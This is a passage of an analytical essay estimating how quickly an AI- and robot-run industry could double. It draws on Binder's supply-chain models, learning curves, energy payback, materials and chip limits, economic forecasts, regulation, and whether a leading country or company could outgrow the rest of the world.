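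A cruder comparison uses weight. A modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars within a year. For example, 500,000 cars of 1.8 tonnes weigh 900,000 tonnes, and a plant with a million square metres of floor might weigh a million tonnes. But most of that weight is concrete, which is easy to make, while the machine tools that limit the plant's growth weigh little. The plant also buys steel and parts from others. If its suppliers' plants weighed twice as much as the car factory itself, it would take more than three years to make cars weighing as much as the whole supply chain. Still, the comparison shows that the need to move and shape enough material would not prevent industry from doubling in a few years.

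### Counting the whole supply chain

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes the suppliers. Binder starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record how much each of 398 sectors buys from every other. He adds the equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates the fastest growth the economy could sustain if it reinvested all its output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

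An economy with a single product shows how it works. For each dollar of yearly output, let a be the value of the materials and energy used up, b the value of the capital needed, and d the share of that capital that wears out each year. Whatever remains can become new capital, so

g = (1 − a − d × b) / b.

With illustrative values of a = 0.5, b = 0.7 and d = 0.08, g is 0.63 and the economy doubles in 1.1 years. The full model does this calculation for every sector at once and finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the highest rate. In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%.

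The table shows how Binder's result changes as he adds more costs. The results are for plants that run around the clock, with realistic breaks for maintenance.

| Costs included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, materials and wear only | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Also robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Also mining and fuel that need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 |
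| Also a month's delay for equipment and six months' for buildings | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Also an illustrative share of output for consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 |

If every plant could run all 168 hours of the week, the doubling time would fall from 1.2 years to nine months. If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 0.9 years to 1.5.

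This is the best published estimate because it uses only processes that already run somewhere and counts all the suppliers. Its weakness is that it averages over each sector, and machinery as a whole can double quickly even if one kind of machine can't. A forum post introducing Forethought's interview with Binder also fairly points out that his work shows such growth is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is.

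### Why the first doubling takes longest

An economy that makes mostly consumer goods and services can't switch to making machines overnight. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder first treats this as a problem of starting capital. Investors put a share s of today's yearly output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If each dollar of yearly output needs c dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old economy after

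t = ln(1 + g × c / s) / g.

With g = 0.6 and c = 3, investing 13% of output gives a wait of 4.5 years, and investing 0.1% gives 12.5 years, close to Binder's results of about five and twelve. The wait less than triples when investment falls by a factor of 130, because most of the growth comes from the new sector itself.

Binder's detailed model follows 71 sectors and holds consumption at today's level, so that nobody becomes poorer. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors, and Binder uses them to measure the size of the economy because everything needs energy.

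| Energy output compared with today | Years at present working hours | Years with plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures assume that new plants start working as soon as someone pays for them. Realistic construction delays raise the 2.4-year estimate to about four years. If half of all output also goes to consumers, and the average delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3 years. Converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, because people still use most of them and some, such as houses, are poorly suited to manufacturing.

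This helps explain an inconsistency in Forethought's note. The main text estimates that the first doubling of robots would take around a year, but the appendix concludes with "a few years", just after giving reasons to expect a shorter time. A year is a fair estimate for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and a few years is fair for one that starts with today's mix. The number of robots alone could grow much faster than either figure suggests, because there are so few of them and robot makers can use factories from other industries.

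*AI 2027* relies on that kind of borrowing to reach a million robots a month. That rate is plausible for a single product but doesn't show how fast the whole economy can grow. Binder cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, and the scenario's rate of 12 million a year falls within that range. Binder's own model is slower and passes 20 million robots in total around year four.

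### How each doubling could become shorter

The discussion so far assumes that technology stays the same, but manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, a pattern called a learning curve or experience curve. If robots and factories cost half as much to make, the same output builds twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

Forethought found no reliable data for robots, so it looked at other industries. In chemicals, costs halved after production doubled one to ten times. Halving costs took one to 2.5 doublings in computer hardware and about three in the economy as a whole. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

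If the first doubling takes a year and each later one is shorter than the last by the same proportion, the time until industry doubles in a month depends heavily on how quickly production improves with experience.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Years until industry doubles in a month | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 12 times |
| 3 | 4.4 | About 1,700 times |
| 5 | 7.1 | About 250,000 times |

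Forethought's figure for computer chips is far outside this range. It has the cost halving after only 0.2 doublings, or a 15% increase. Critics answer that each doubling in the number of chips made cuts the cost by 20–30%, so halving it takes two to three doublings. The two figures seem to measure different things. Forethought's comes from an economics paper that counts total research spending instead of units made, and chip costs have fallen much faster than that total has grown. Counting units is better for a forecast based on the number of robots, and by that measure chips are similar to other industries.

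Forecasters also disagree about how superhuman AI would change these curves. If it learns ten times as much from each robot, some expect a one-time gain, equivalent to manufacturers having already made ten times as many robots. If the doubling time halves with every three doublings of cumulative production, that gain would cut it by slightly more than half, and progress would then continue at the old pace. Others expect the advantage to keep growing, because better understanding can replace almost any amount of practice. Modern engineers, for example, can calculate the right design for a rope bridge before building it, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures to find it.

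The second view is plausible for problems that theory can solve, but cost reductions have limits. *AI 2027* similarly argues that if ordinary software research would reach its limits in five to ten years, research a hundred times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then stop. Learning curves may therefore be steeper with superhuman AI but flatten sooner.

### What biology suggests about top speed

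Living things can copy themselves much faster than any factory does. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to make the products of a modern economy, so Forethought looks at animals with brains. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double in days. Rats take about six weeks. Forethought infers from these examples that the shortest doubling time for a robot-run industry is likely days or weeks.

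Forethought's note first called this estimate an upper bound on the speed of growth. A reader objected that it should be a lower bound, since evolution doesn't necessarily produce the fastest possible design, just as the cheetah's speed isn't a limit for machines. A co-author replied that "upper bound" had been wrong and that the estimate could be too high or too low. Engineers may do better than evolution, but a machine that can build a steel mill may take longer to copy itself than a fruit fly does. The reply seems right, because biology shows that fast copying is possible, but not that a complete industry could copy itself as fast.

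Another reader suggested combining the two. Engineered flies would multiply quickly and then merge into large biological robots. Starting with 1,000 flies of one milligram each and doubling every two days, they would reach the mass of ten billion 100-kilogram robots in

log₂(10¹⁵) × 2 ≈ 100 days.

Davidson and Hadshar replied that metamorphosis transforms one animal rather than joining millions, that larger and more sophisticated animals generally reproduce more slowly, and that nobody knows how such creatures would take instructions. Food is also a problem, because the flies would have to gain half a billion tonnes in the last two days alone. Feeding them would first require a vast farming industry, which would take longer to build than the flies would take to breed.

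Nanotechnology, which would build self-copying machines atom by atom, might avoid some of these problems. Small machines can copy themselves faster because they have more surface area relative to their volume, which lets them take in materials more quickly. But any estimate of their doubling time is a guess, because their design is unknown.

### Energy

Every machine takes energy to make, which limits how fast industry can grow no matter how clever the designer is. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. If that is P years, a solar-powered economy can't grow faster than 1/P a year, even if all its energy goes into making more panels, so its doubling time is at least 0.69 × P years.

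Critics of the fastest forecasts point out that today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that this does limit growth with present technology. In its model of an economy that runs entirely on electricity from today's solar equipment, power generation takes 1.6 years to reproduce its own inputs, longer than any other sector. The economy can then grow by at most 48% a year, compared with 115% if it runs mostly on fossil fuels.

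The reply is that panels don't have to be so heavy. Duckweed, a small floating plant, lives on sunlight and can double in days. A normal panel contains glass and metal that help it last 25 years, but an economy that doubles every few months could use one that lasts a single year. Binder designed such a panel with the help of the AI model Claude. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, with two very thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that turns light into electricity. At a sunny site it would deliver

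200 W × 25% × 0.8 = 40 W

per square metre, averaged over day and night. Making it takes about 4.1 million joules, so it pays back in roughly 28 hours. Batteries, power converters and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line raise this to 10.4 days.

The factories that make the panels take energy too, and fast growth makes them a heavier burden, because each factory has had less time to produce anything. Binder estimates this extra payback time as 154 × g days, where g is now the growth rate per day. At the highest possible rate,

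g × (10.4 + 154 × g) = 1,

which gives g = 0.054, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building the factories make it 16 days. Transport that added up to 12 days at every step would still leave the doubling time at a month or less.

This is a good answer to the claim that energy physics rules out doubling in less than a year, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could build the system soon. Perovskite panels of this type are not yet in large-scale use. The design also needs one of the battery's catalysts to last a year, and in tests it has lasted only hundreds of hours. Binder allows for decades of engineering progress, which superhuman AI would have to compress into less time. Even if the system were built, it would only stop energy from being the tightest limit on growth. In his present-day model, making energy free raises the top growth rate from 115% to about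 150%, and the machine-tool and steel industries then become the limit.

If advanced nanotechnology stored power overnight and sent it across a continent, it would need batteries and cables with much the same physical limits, and its energy supply would still take weeks to double. If it used power where it was collected, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

### Materials and waste heat

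Fast growth would also use up the best mines. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder tests what happens if mining and drilling need more equipment for the same output. If they need five times as much, the growth rate falls from 79% a year to 50%. If they need ten times as much, it falls to 32%, and industry takes a little over two years to double. Most of that drop comes from oil and gas. For metals alone, he expects the growth rate to fall by about two percentage points over the first several doublings.

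Oil is the more serious constraint, because building enough to quadruple the economy would use up most of the oil that remains. At the costs expected for 2030, an economy that ran on nuclear power could grow at 50% a year, and one that ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage could grow at 45%. Both would double in about a year and a half. Four hours of storage is too little to last through the night, so the true solar figure is lower. Coal is plentiful, but burning enough of it would be disastrous for the climate.

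The lightweight solar system would have enough of most elements at first. Binder compares its needs with known reserves, starting from present world energy use of 18 terawatts. At 100 terawatts, demand for iodine and caesium would exceed reserves, though seawater contains more iodine and other panel designs could do without caesium. Tin would run short before 1,000 terawatts, and copper soon afterwards unless miners open up lower-quality deposits.

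Forethought argues that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better mining methods. Critics reply that the supply of land limited the economy for most of history. Both claims can be true, since the economy escaped that limit only recently, with better technology. The past two centuries are encouraging, but growth was only a few per cent a year, so people had decades to find each substitute, and at one doubling a year they would have months.

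Heat sets the final limit on Earth, because almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. A 2011 article, Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2*, warns that if energy use kept growing at its historical rate of 2.9% a year, the planet would become unbearably hot within a few hundred years. Faster growth brings that date much closer. Forethought uses 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or 10¹⁶ watts, as a rough ceiling. From 18 terawatts, industry would reach it after

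log₂(10¹⁶ / 1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 9 doublings.

That would take about 220 years at 2.9% a year, but nine years at one doubling a year. If the energy came from nuclear fusion, it would warm the planet by roughly 4 to 5°C, based on a simple heat-balance calculation. Solar power would add less heat, because most of the sunlight would have become heat anyway.

This ceiling also weakens one of Forethought's arguments for extreme speeds. Forethought calculates that 10¹⁶ watts could run 10¹⁴ robots that use as much power as a human body, about a billion times as many humanoids as manufacturers have made so far. It treats this increase as room for learning, which would cut the doubling time from a year to a few days on its cautious assumptions and to a few hours on its middle ones. But factories, mines and power stations are already a huge industry, and measured by energy, that industry can grow only about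 550-fold before it reaches the ceiling. If costs halve with every three doublings, the doubling time would then fall to about six weeks, and if they halve with every five, to a little over three months. To double in days, industry would have to learn faster than that or use much less energy for each machine.

### Whether chips would hold back everything else

Robots need computing power as well as bodies. Binder uses an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain, though the plausible range spans four powers of ten. A robot working around the clock would therefore need about one H100-equivalent. The table compares the needs of 20 million robots, about as many as Binder's model has in year four, with the chips that fabs could make by then. It assumes that output starts at 58 million H100-equivalents a year and doubles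 every 35 months, as in the little-help case, for a total of about 390 million over four years.

| Operations per second for each robot | H100-equivalents for 20 million robots | Share of four years' output |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2 million | 0.5% |
| 10¹⁵ | 20 million | 5% |
| 10¹⁶ | 200 million | 52% |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 billion | 5 times the total |

At the central estimate, chips are not an obstacle. They would become one if robots needed ten times as much computing, because chip owners might earn more by using the chips for office work and research instead.

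Older chips could control many of the robots. On average, each robot would need about 3.2 of Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 processors. If TSMC's 7-nanometre lines can handle 150,000 wafers a month, and each wafer gives 29 working processors as in the earlier yield example, the lines could supply

150,000 × 12 × 29 / 3.2 ≈ 16 million robots a year

without any EUV machines, provided that the processors get enough memory and packaging. That is more than the 12 million a year in *AI 2027*. A model small enough to run on three chips also avoids most of the slow connections that make old processors a poor choice for the largest AI systems. Motors and sensors need only simple chips, which many companies make with older processes.

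Companies could make up for slow chipmaking by starting fabs early, at little cost to the economy. In Binder's model, buying equipment L years before it works multiplies its effective cost by e^(g × L), where g is the growth rate, because of the growth lost in the meantime. At 59% growth a year and a delay of two and a half years, chips would effectively cost about 4.4 times as much. If data centres take up 0.5% of output, this would raise their share to about 2%.

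In the early years, however, nobody will have started the extra fabs two and a half years ahead. The slow first doubling gives chipmakers some time to catch up. If the economy doubles after 4.3 years, leading-edge chip output will have grown 2.8-fold by then, even with little help from AI. When the economy reaches four times its original size, after 6.6 years, chip output will be 4.8 times its original level. After that the economy doubles every 1.2 years, and when it reaches eight times its original size, chip output will be only 6.4 times its original level. On these figures, chips start to hold back growth during the third doubling, unless ASML expands faster or robots can work with fewer chips.

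Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck, but in a comment posted as djbinder he admits that he hasn't studied the question in detail and that a larger sector in his data could be masking the problem. He also says growth could slow sharply if AI systems needed 1,000 times as much computing as his central estimate, though he expects falling costs to remove that obstacle before long. At 1,000 times his estimate, the first 20 million robots would need 20 billion H100-equivalents, about 50 times what the fabs in the table could make in four years.

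## Economic and political arguments about the pace

A robot-run industry could double about once a year if its owners reinvested almost everything it made and nobody stopped or slowed them. Most economists expect much slower growth. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Much of that spread comes from different expectations about AI itself, and the rest comes from arguments about scarce inputs, saving, regulation and politics that would still apply after an intelligence explosion.

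### What the growth forecasts assume

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collects 14 forecasts, and in nine of them AI adds between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Two others, in which AI eventually does all human work, are far higher. Cunningham reports that one of these, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, gives growth of about 18% a year if AI automates everything within 20 years. The other, from Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025), gives about 30% a year by 2035 on the model's standard settings, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect such growth in the United States within ten years.

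The low forecasts describe AI much like today's. Daron Acemoglu's is the lowest, at 0.07 percentage points a year. He assumes that AI could help with 20% of tasks, that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that automation cuts labour spending on each automated task by 27%. AI therefore affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks, and productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. Goldman Sachs forecasts 1.5 points a year and leaves out physical and outdoor jobs. Superhuman AI with capable robots would change all these inputs, so we can't use these forecasts to estimate how fast industry would grow after an intelligence explosion.

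In an earlier draft, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Cunningham complains that most academic forecasts assume no further progress in AI. He knew of only two concrete forecasts for an economy with human-level AI, one by Korinek and Suh and the other from GATE. But different assumptions about AI don't fully explain why economic forecasts differ, since, as he notes, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect rapid progress in AI but little change in economic trends.

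In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which robots work effectively in homes and factories anywhere in the world (Wladawsky-Berger 2026). If this happened, they predicted, annual growth would reach only 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025 (Marginal Revolution, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, 2026). At 3.5%, an economy takes 20 years to double. Doubts about AI progress can't explain this forecast, because it assumes very capable AI. The survey's explanations include the long delays that followed earlier inventions, though the scenario may also fall short of superhuman AI.

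### Inputs that stay scarce

Economists who expect slow growth often argue that production needs many different things at once, so the scarcest holds back the rest. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu give a standard model of this. Output is

Y = A × (average of Iᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Iᵢ is the amount of work that people or machines put into task i, A is productivity and ρ measures how easily one task can replace another. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). When σ is below 1, doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing less of another.

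Take ρ = −1, so that σ is 0.5. Suppose that robots take over 90% of tasks and do ten times as much work on each, while people go on doing the other 10% as before. Output then rises by a factor of

1 / (0.9 / 10 + 0.1) ≈ 5.3.

If the robots do 1,000 times as much work, output grows only 9.9-fold, and more robots can never raise it more than tenfold. If the people whose jobs disappear move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get ten times as many workers, and the ceiling rises to 100-fold.

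| Share of tasks that still need people | Highest output if workers stay in their old tasks | Highest output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Estimates of σ between capital and labour in the American economy range from 0.45 to 0.87, so the table is close to the pessimistic end. But those estimates are based on machines that needed human operators, so they may be a poor guide to robots that don't.

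These ceilings limit the economy's eventual size much more than its initial growth rate. At one doubling a year, industry would take 3.3 years to grow tenfold and 6.6 to grow 100-fold. Someone who thinks people will always do a tenth of all tasks can therefore still expect several years of extraordinary growth.

The argument is strongest for the period before robots are common, when AI makes thinking abundant but physical work still needs people. If half of all tasks are physical, unlimited thinking would at most double output, or quadruple it if office workers took manual jobs. AI could raise this limit by making manual workers more productive, and capable robots would mostly remove it. The remaining constraints would be jobs that the law or customers reserve for people, and inputs that nobody can manufacture, such as land.

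*GATE* includes such an input. Its production function is

Y = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ,

where T is the work done by people and AI, K is capital, F is a fixed input such as land, and α and μ measure how much capital and the fixed input matter. If μ is 0.1 (an illustrative value) and both T and K grow 100-fold, output grows 100^0.9 ≈ 63-fold. The fixed input slows growth without stopping it. But this formula assumes that extra machines can always make up for missing land, which becomes less believable as land fills up.

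A more serious weakness for our purpose is that GATE lets AI take over any task, manual or mental, once developers have used enough computing power to train it. The GATE paper lists this among its limitations. Cunningham reports that GATE reaches full automation in 2034, when world output is ten times its starting level, but that date includes no separate wait for robots. The model can show how full automation would affect the economy, but not how long after superhuman AI that automation would come.

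### Who would pay for the expansion

Someone has to pay for fabs and robots before they earn anything. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much of its output an economy must save to grow by more than 30% a year. The condition is

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where c is the cost of enough hardware to replace one worker and s is the share of output saved. They put c at about $15,000, which requires a saving rate of 20%, a level that Western countries have reached. That cost covers computing but not robot bodies. A $100,000 robot that works three shifts adds about $33,000 per worker, which raises the necessary saving rate to 45%, somewhat above the 40% they cite from East Asia. If matching a human brain took ten times as much computing as they assume, no saving rate would be high enough at 2023 prices, though hardware has become cheaper since.

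Whether people would save that much depends on how they value the future. Someone who expects to be twice as rich next year has little reason to go without anything today. A standard formula for the return that savers demand is

r = β + η × g,

where β is impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If the most that a robot-run economy could earn on its investments is R, it will grow at g = (R − β) / η. The table uses the 59% a year from Binder's model with construction delays for R and assumes that β is 2%.

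| η | Share of net output reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 57% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 48% | 29% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 32% | 19% | 3.6 |

Ordinary preferences could therefore triple the doubling time even if engineers and governments caused no delay. But average households may not be the ones deciding how much to reinvest. If a few companies or governments own the robots, those owners would soon have more money than they could spend on themselves. A government in an arms race might reinvest nearly everything, so the first row seems more likely under military rivalry and the others in peacetime.

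Building faster also costs more. In *GATE*, the price of new capital rises by a factor of about 1 + a × g / 2, where g is the speed of expansion and a is roughly the time in which the capital stock could double without serious extra cost. If a is three years, machines cost about twice the normal price in an economy that doubles every year.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made $381 billion of capital investments in 2025 and planned about $755 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure equals 2.4% of American output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% during the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. They estimate that justifying this spending would take 5 to 58 percentage points of extra growth in total by 2030, or roughly 1 to 12 a year, a range wide enough to support both sides of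 the argument about pace.

By contrast, the ideal investor in GATE would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, roughly 65 times what those five companies spent. That investor knows that AI will eventually automate all work, something real investors don't know. The arrival of superhuman AI would remove much of their doubt, although they might still fear that governments would tax or seize the profits.

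Sceptics also argue that if investors expected explosive growth, they would save less and borrow more, which should push up real interest rates. Cunningham notes that this hasn't happened. But interest rates can stay low even if investors take very fast growth seriously. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the possibility of an AI boom raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because people facing a very uncertain future also want safe assets. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about three percentage points.

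### Regulation, land and public resistance

Governments could restrict large training runs, limit the data that developers may use or ban AI from certain jobs. Limits on training or data would come too late once superhuman AI existed, so laws about what it may do would matter most. A law that reserved 10% of tasks for people would create the kind of bottleneck described above.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which is imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power, because AI would bring so much wealth and military power. They point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but both were smuggled out, and Parliament had given up on the bans by the 1840s.

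That history shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, which is a different problem from getting permission to build at home. Erdil and Besiroglu are asking whether regulation could keep growth at normal rates for several decades, and by that standard a five-year delay would be a failure of regulation. But that delay would more than double the time to a new fab in every case estimated earlier.

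Cunningham cites an IMF study of Europe as a rough guide to the present effect of regulation. It found that rules on occupations, safety and data could cut AI's productivity gains by over 30% if they halved AI's usefulness in the work they cover. If rules cut a robot economy's growth rate by the same proportion, a doubling time of 1.2 years would become 1.7 years.

Fabs take up very little land, so finding sites for them would probably cause little trouble, but solar power would need far more. At 40 watts per square metre, the average output of Binder's lightweight solar panel, doubling the world's present energy use would take 450,000 square kilometres, about the area of Sweden. Five doublings would take 14 million, nearly a tenth of all land. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, enough for the first four doublings. But countries without large deserts would have to import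 the power or build on land used for farms, homes and nature reserves, and the land's owners and neighbours would object.

People would also have economic reasons to resist. The economists in the survey expect rapid AI progress to cut the share of American adults in the labour force to 55% by 2050 and to leave the richest tenth with 80% of all wealth. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages fall by about 85%. Voters facing such losses could block new factories long before shortages of land or steel limited construction.

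A government could buy off much of this opposition if growth were fast enough. If workers now receive 70% of output, an economy four times as large could pay them all their present wages with 17.5% of its output. But the economy would take about four years just to double, and people could lose their jobs in the first year. Governments would have to borrow against later growth or persuade people to wait for it.

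Supporters of a fast expansion reply that a few places with permissive rules would be enough, such as the special economic zones in *AI 2027*. Suppose that only zones with 1% of the world's industry allow unrestricted growth, that they double every year and that everyone else stands still. World industry doubles when

0.99 + 0.01 × 2ᵗ = 2,

or after about 6.7 years. With 10% of the world's industry the wait is 3.5 years, so even widespread resistance would delay the expansion by years rather than decades. Chips are the weak point, because a zone in Texas or Shenzhen would still need lithography machines from the Netherlands and mirrors from Germany. The governments of those countries could slow the zone's growth without having any authority over it.

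### A deliberate slowdown

Countries might also agree to expand slowly because they fear losing control of AI or want time to decide how to share its benefits. The most detailed proposal is Plan A, the agreement in *AI 2040* to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that governments would accept it. He argues that a shared fear of disaster doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites or who gains from the delay. Plan A gives Chinese companies time to catch up, which may appeal to the Chinese government but could make the deal unacceptable to the US government.

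Friedman also thinks the plan asks each government to do what it does worst. The United States would have to direct private companies quickly, and China would have to open sensitive sites to outsiders. He reports that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the plan's estimate of a 3–15% chance that the agreement happens at all, this implies a roughly 2–8% chance that it comes into force and works for a decade. Narrower agreements, which Friedman prefers, would be easier to reach.

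An agreement to slow industrial growth would be easier to verify than one about software, because mines, power stations and fabs are hard to hide. But inspectors would have to work fast. Suppose two equal powers agree to grow by 10% a year, but one doubles its industry every year instead. It would be 1.35 times as large as the other after six months, 1.8 times after a year and six times after three years. If it took a year to confirm a violation and another year to agree on a response, the response would come too late. If growth sped up later, there would be even less time to respond.

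### Whether the leader could outgrow everyone else

The main reason to expect countries to reject a slowdown is that they fear falling behind, so it matters whether a lead in AI would last. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether the leading country could dominate the world economy without attacking anyone.

When all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. When growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the biggest economy pulls away. Davidson models this with

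Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t),

where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the pace. The growth rate is then k × Y, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose that the leader starts with 60 units and grows at 6% a year, while everyone else starts with 40 and grows at 4%. After 15 years the leader has 600 units and the others have 100. Eighteen months later it has 6,000 and they have 118. Real growth would hit physical limits, but the leader might dominate long before then.

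This works only for a country with more than half of world output, because smaller economies can trade with one another and grow as a bloc. The United States produces about 25%. Davidson thinks it could pass 50% with a lead in AI, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would reach about 73% (2 / 2.75). The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

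Davidson's main doubt is that other countries could copy the leader's technology by training models on the answers of its AI or taking its robots apart. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services abroad. If an American AI taught German workers to build robots in a German factory, for example, the new industry would be in Germany. He concludes that the leader would have to restrict such sales, at great cost to its own companies. He thinks an American-led bloc is most likely to do this, by extending today's controls on AI chips.

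Daniel Kokotajlo expects a lead to be much more decisive. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argues that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. He also argues that once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human employees will be left to leak it.

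People who share this view add that if everything happens 100 times as fast, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary military progress. A 100-fold speedup may be reasonable for research but not for factories. If AI speeds up construction and machine-making by a factor of 1.2 to 3, six months of building accomplishes what takes seven to 18 months today. The leader might therefore have designs that are 50 years ahead but few factories able to produce them.

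A single company that hopes to outgrow the world faces the same problem. Davidson supposes that it buys $1 trillion of physical capital and then keeps its monopoly on the best AI for nine more months. To overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns, it would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would need 8.6 years. Davidson originally bet against monthly doublings, but later added that they are more plausible if the company starts with the far more capable AI that follows a software explosion.

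A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest could outproduce everyone on the planet. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the resources in space. Claiming them would come only after a large industrial expansion on Earth, so it can't help a leader still waiting for its first new fabs.

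### Trade, monopoly and sabotage in the chip supply chain

Davidson considers a case in which the leader stops trading altogether and every country's output falls to a third. The leader would still have the largest economy, and would recover in about 19 months if its output doubled every year. But it would also lose its supply of new chips, because the Netherlands and Taiwan would keep their machines and fabs, though they would lose access to the best AI. Building a separate supply chain would take nearly four years even if AI tripled the speed of the work, so a leader in a hurry should trade.

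The terms of that trade depend on how long the leader's monopoly lasts. Suppose that better AI would bring ASML and its partner extra profits for 60 months and that a second AI company will catch up in six. If ASML waits, two companies will compete for its business, and it can keep most of the profits from the remaining 54 months. It therefore has little reason to accept less than about 90% of the total profits from the leader today. These numbers are illustrative, and waiting would cost more if the early months were worth more than the later ones. Friedman similarly argues that the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would demand technology, security guarantees or a share of the new industry in return for their cooperation.

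The leader could reverse the balance by using cyberattacks to stop everyone else from developing superhuman AI. ASML would then have no second buyer to wait for, and the leader could keep most of the gains. This is the strongest reason to think a small country or a single company might outgrow the rest of the world. But such sabotage is also the act most likely to provoke the attack or embargo that Kokotajlo's argument rules out, and the leader would be especially vulnerable to an embargo while it still imported its chips.

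A six-month lead would also be too short for the leader to end its dependence on fabs owned by others by building its own. Even with a lot of help from AI, a fab begun on the first day of superhuman AI would take about 12 months to finish its first wafers. A rival six months behind would have superhuman AI half a year before then, unless the leader could hold it back for longer.
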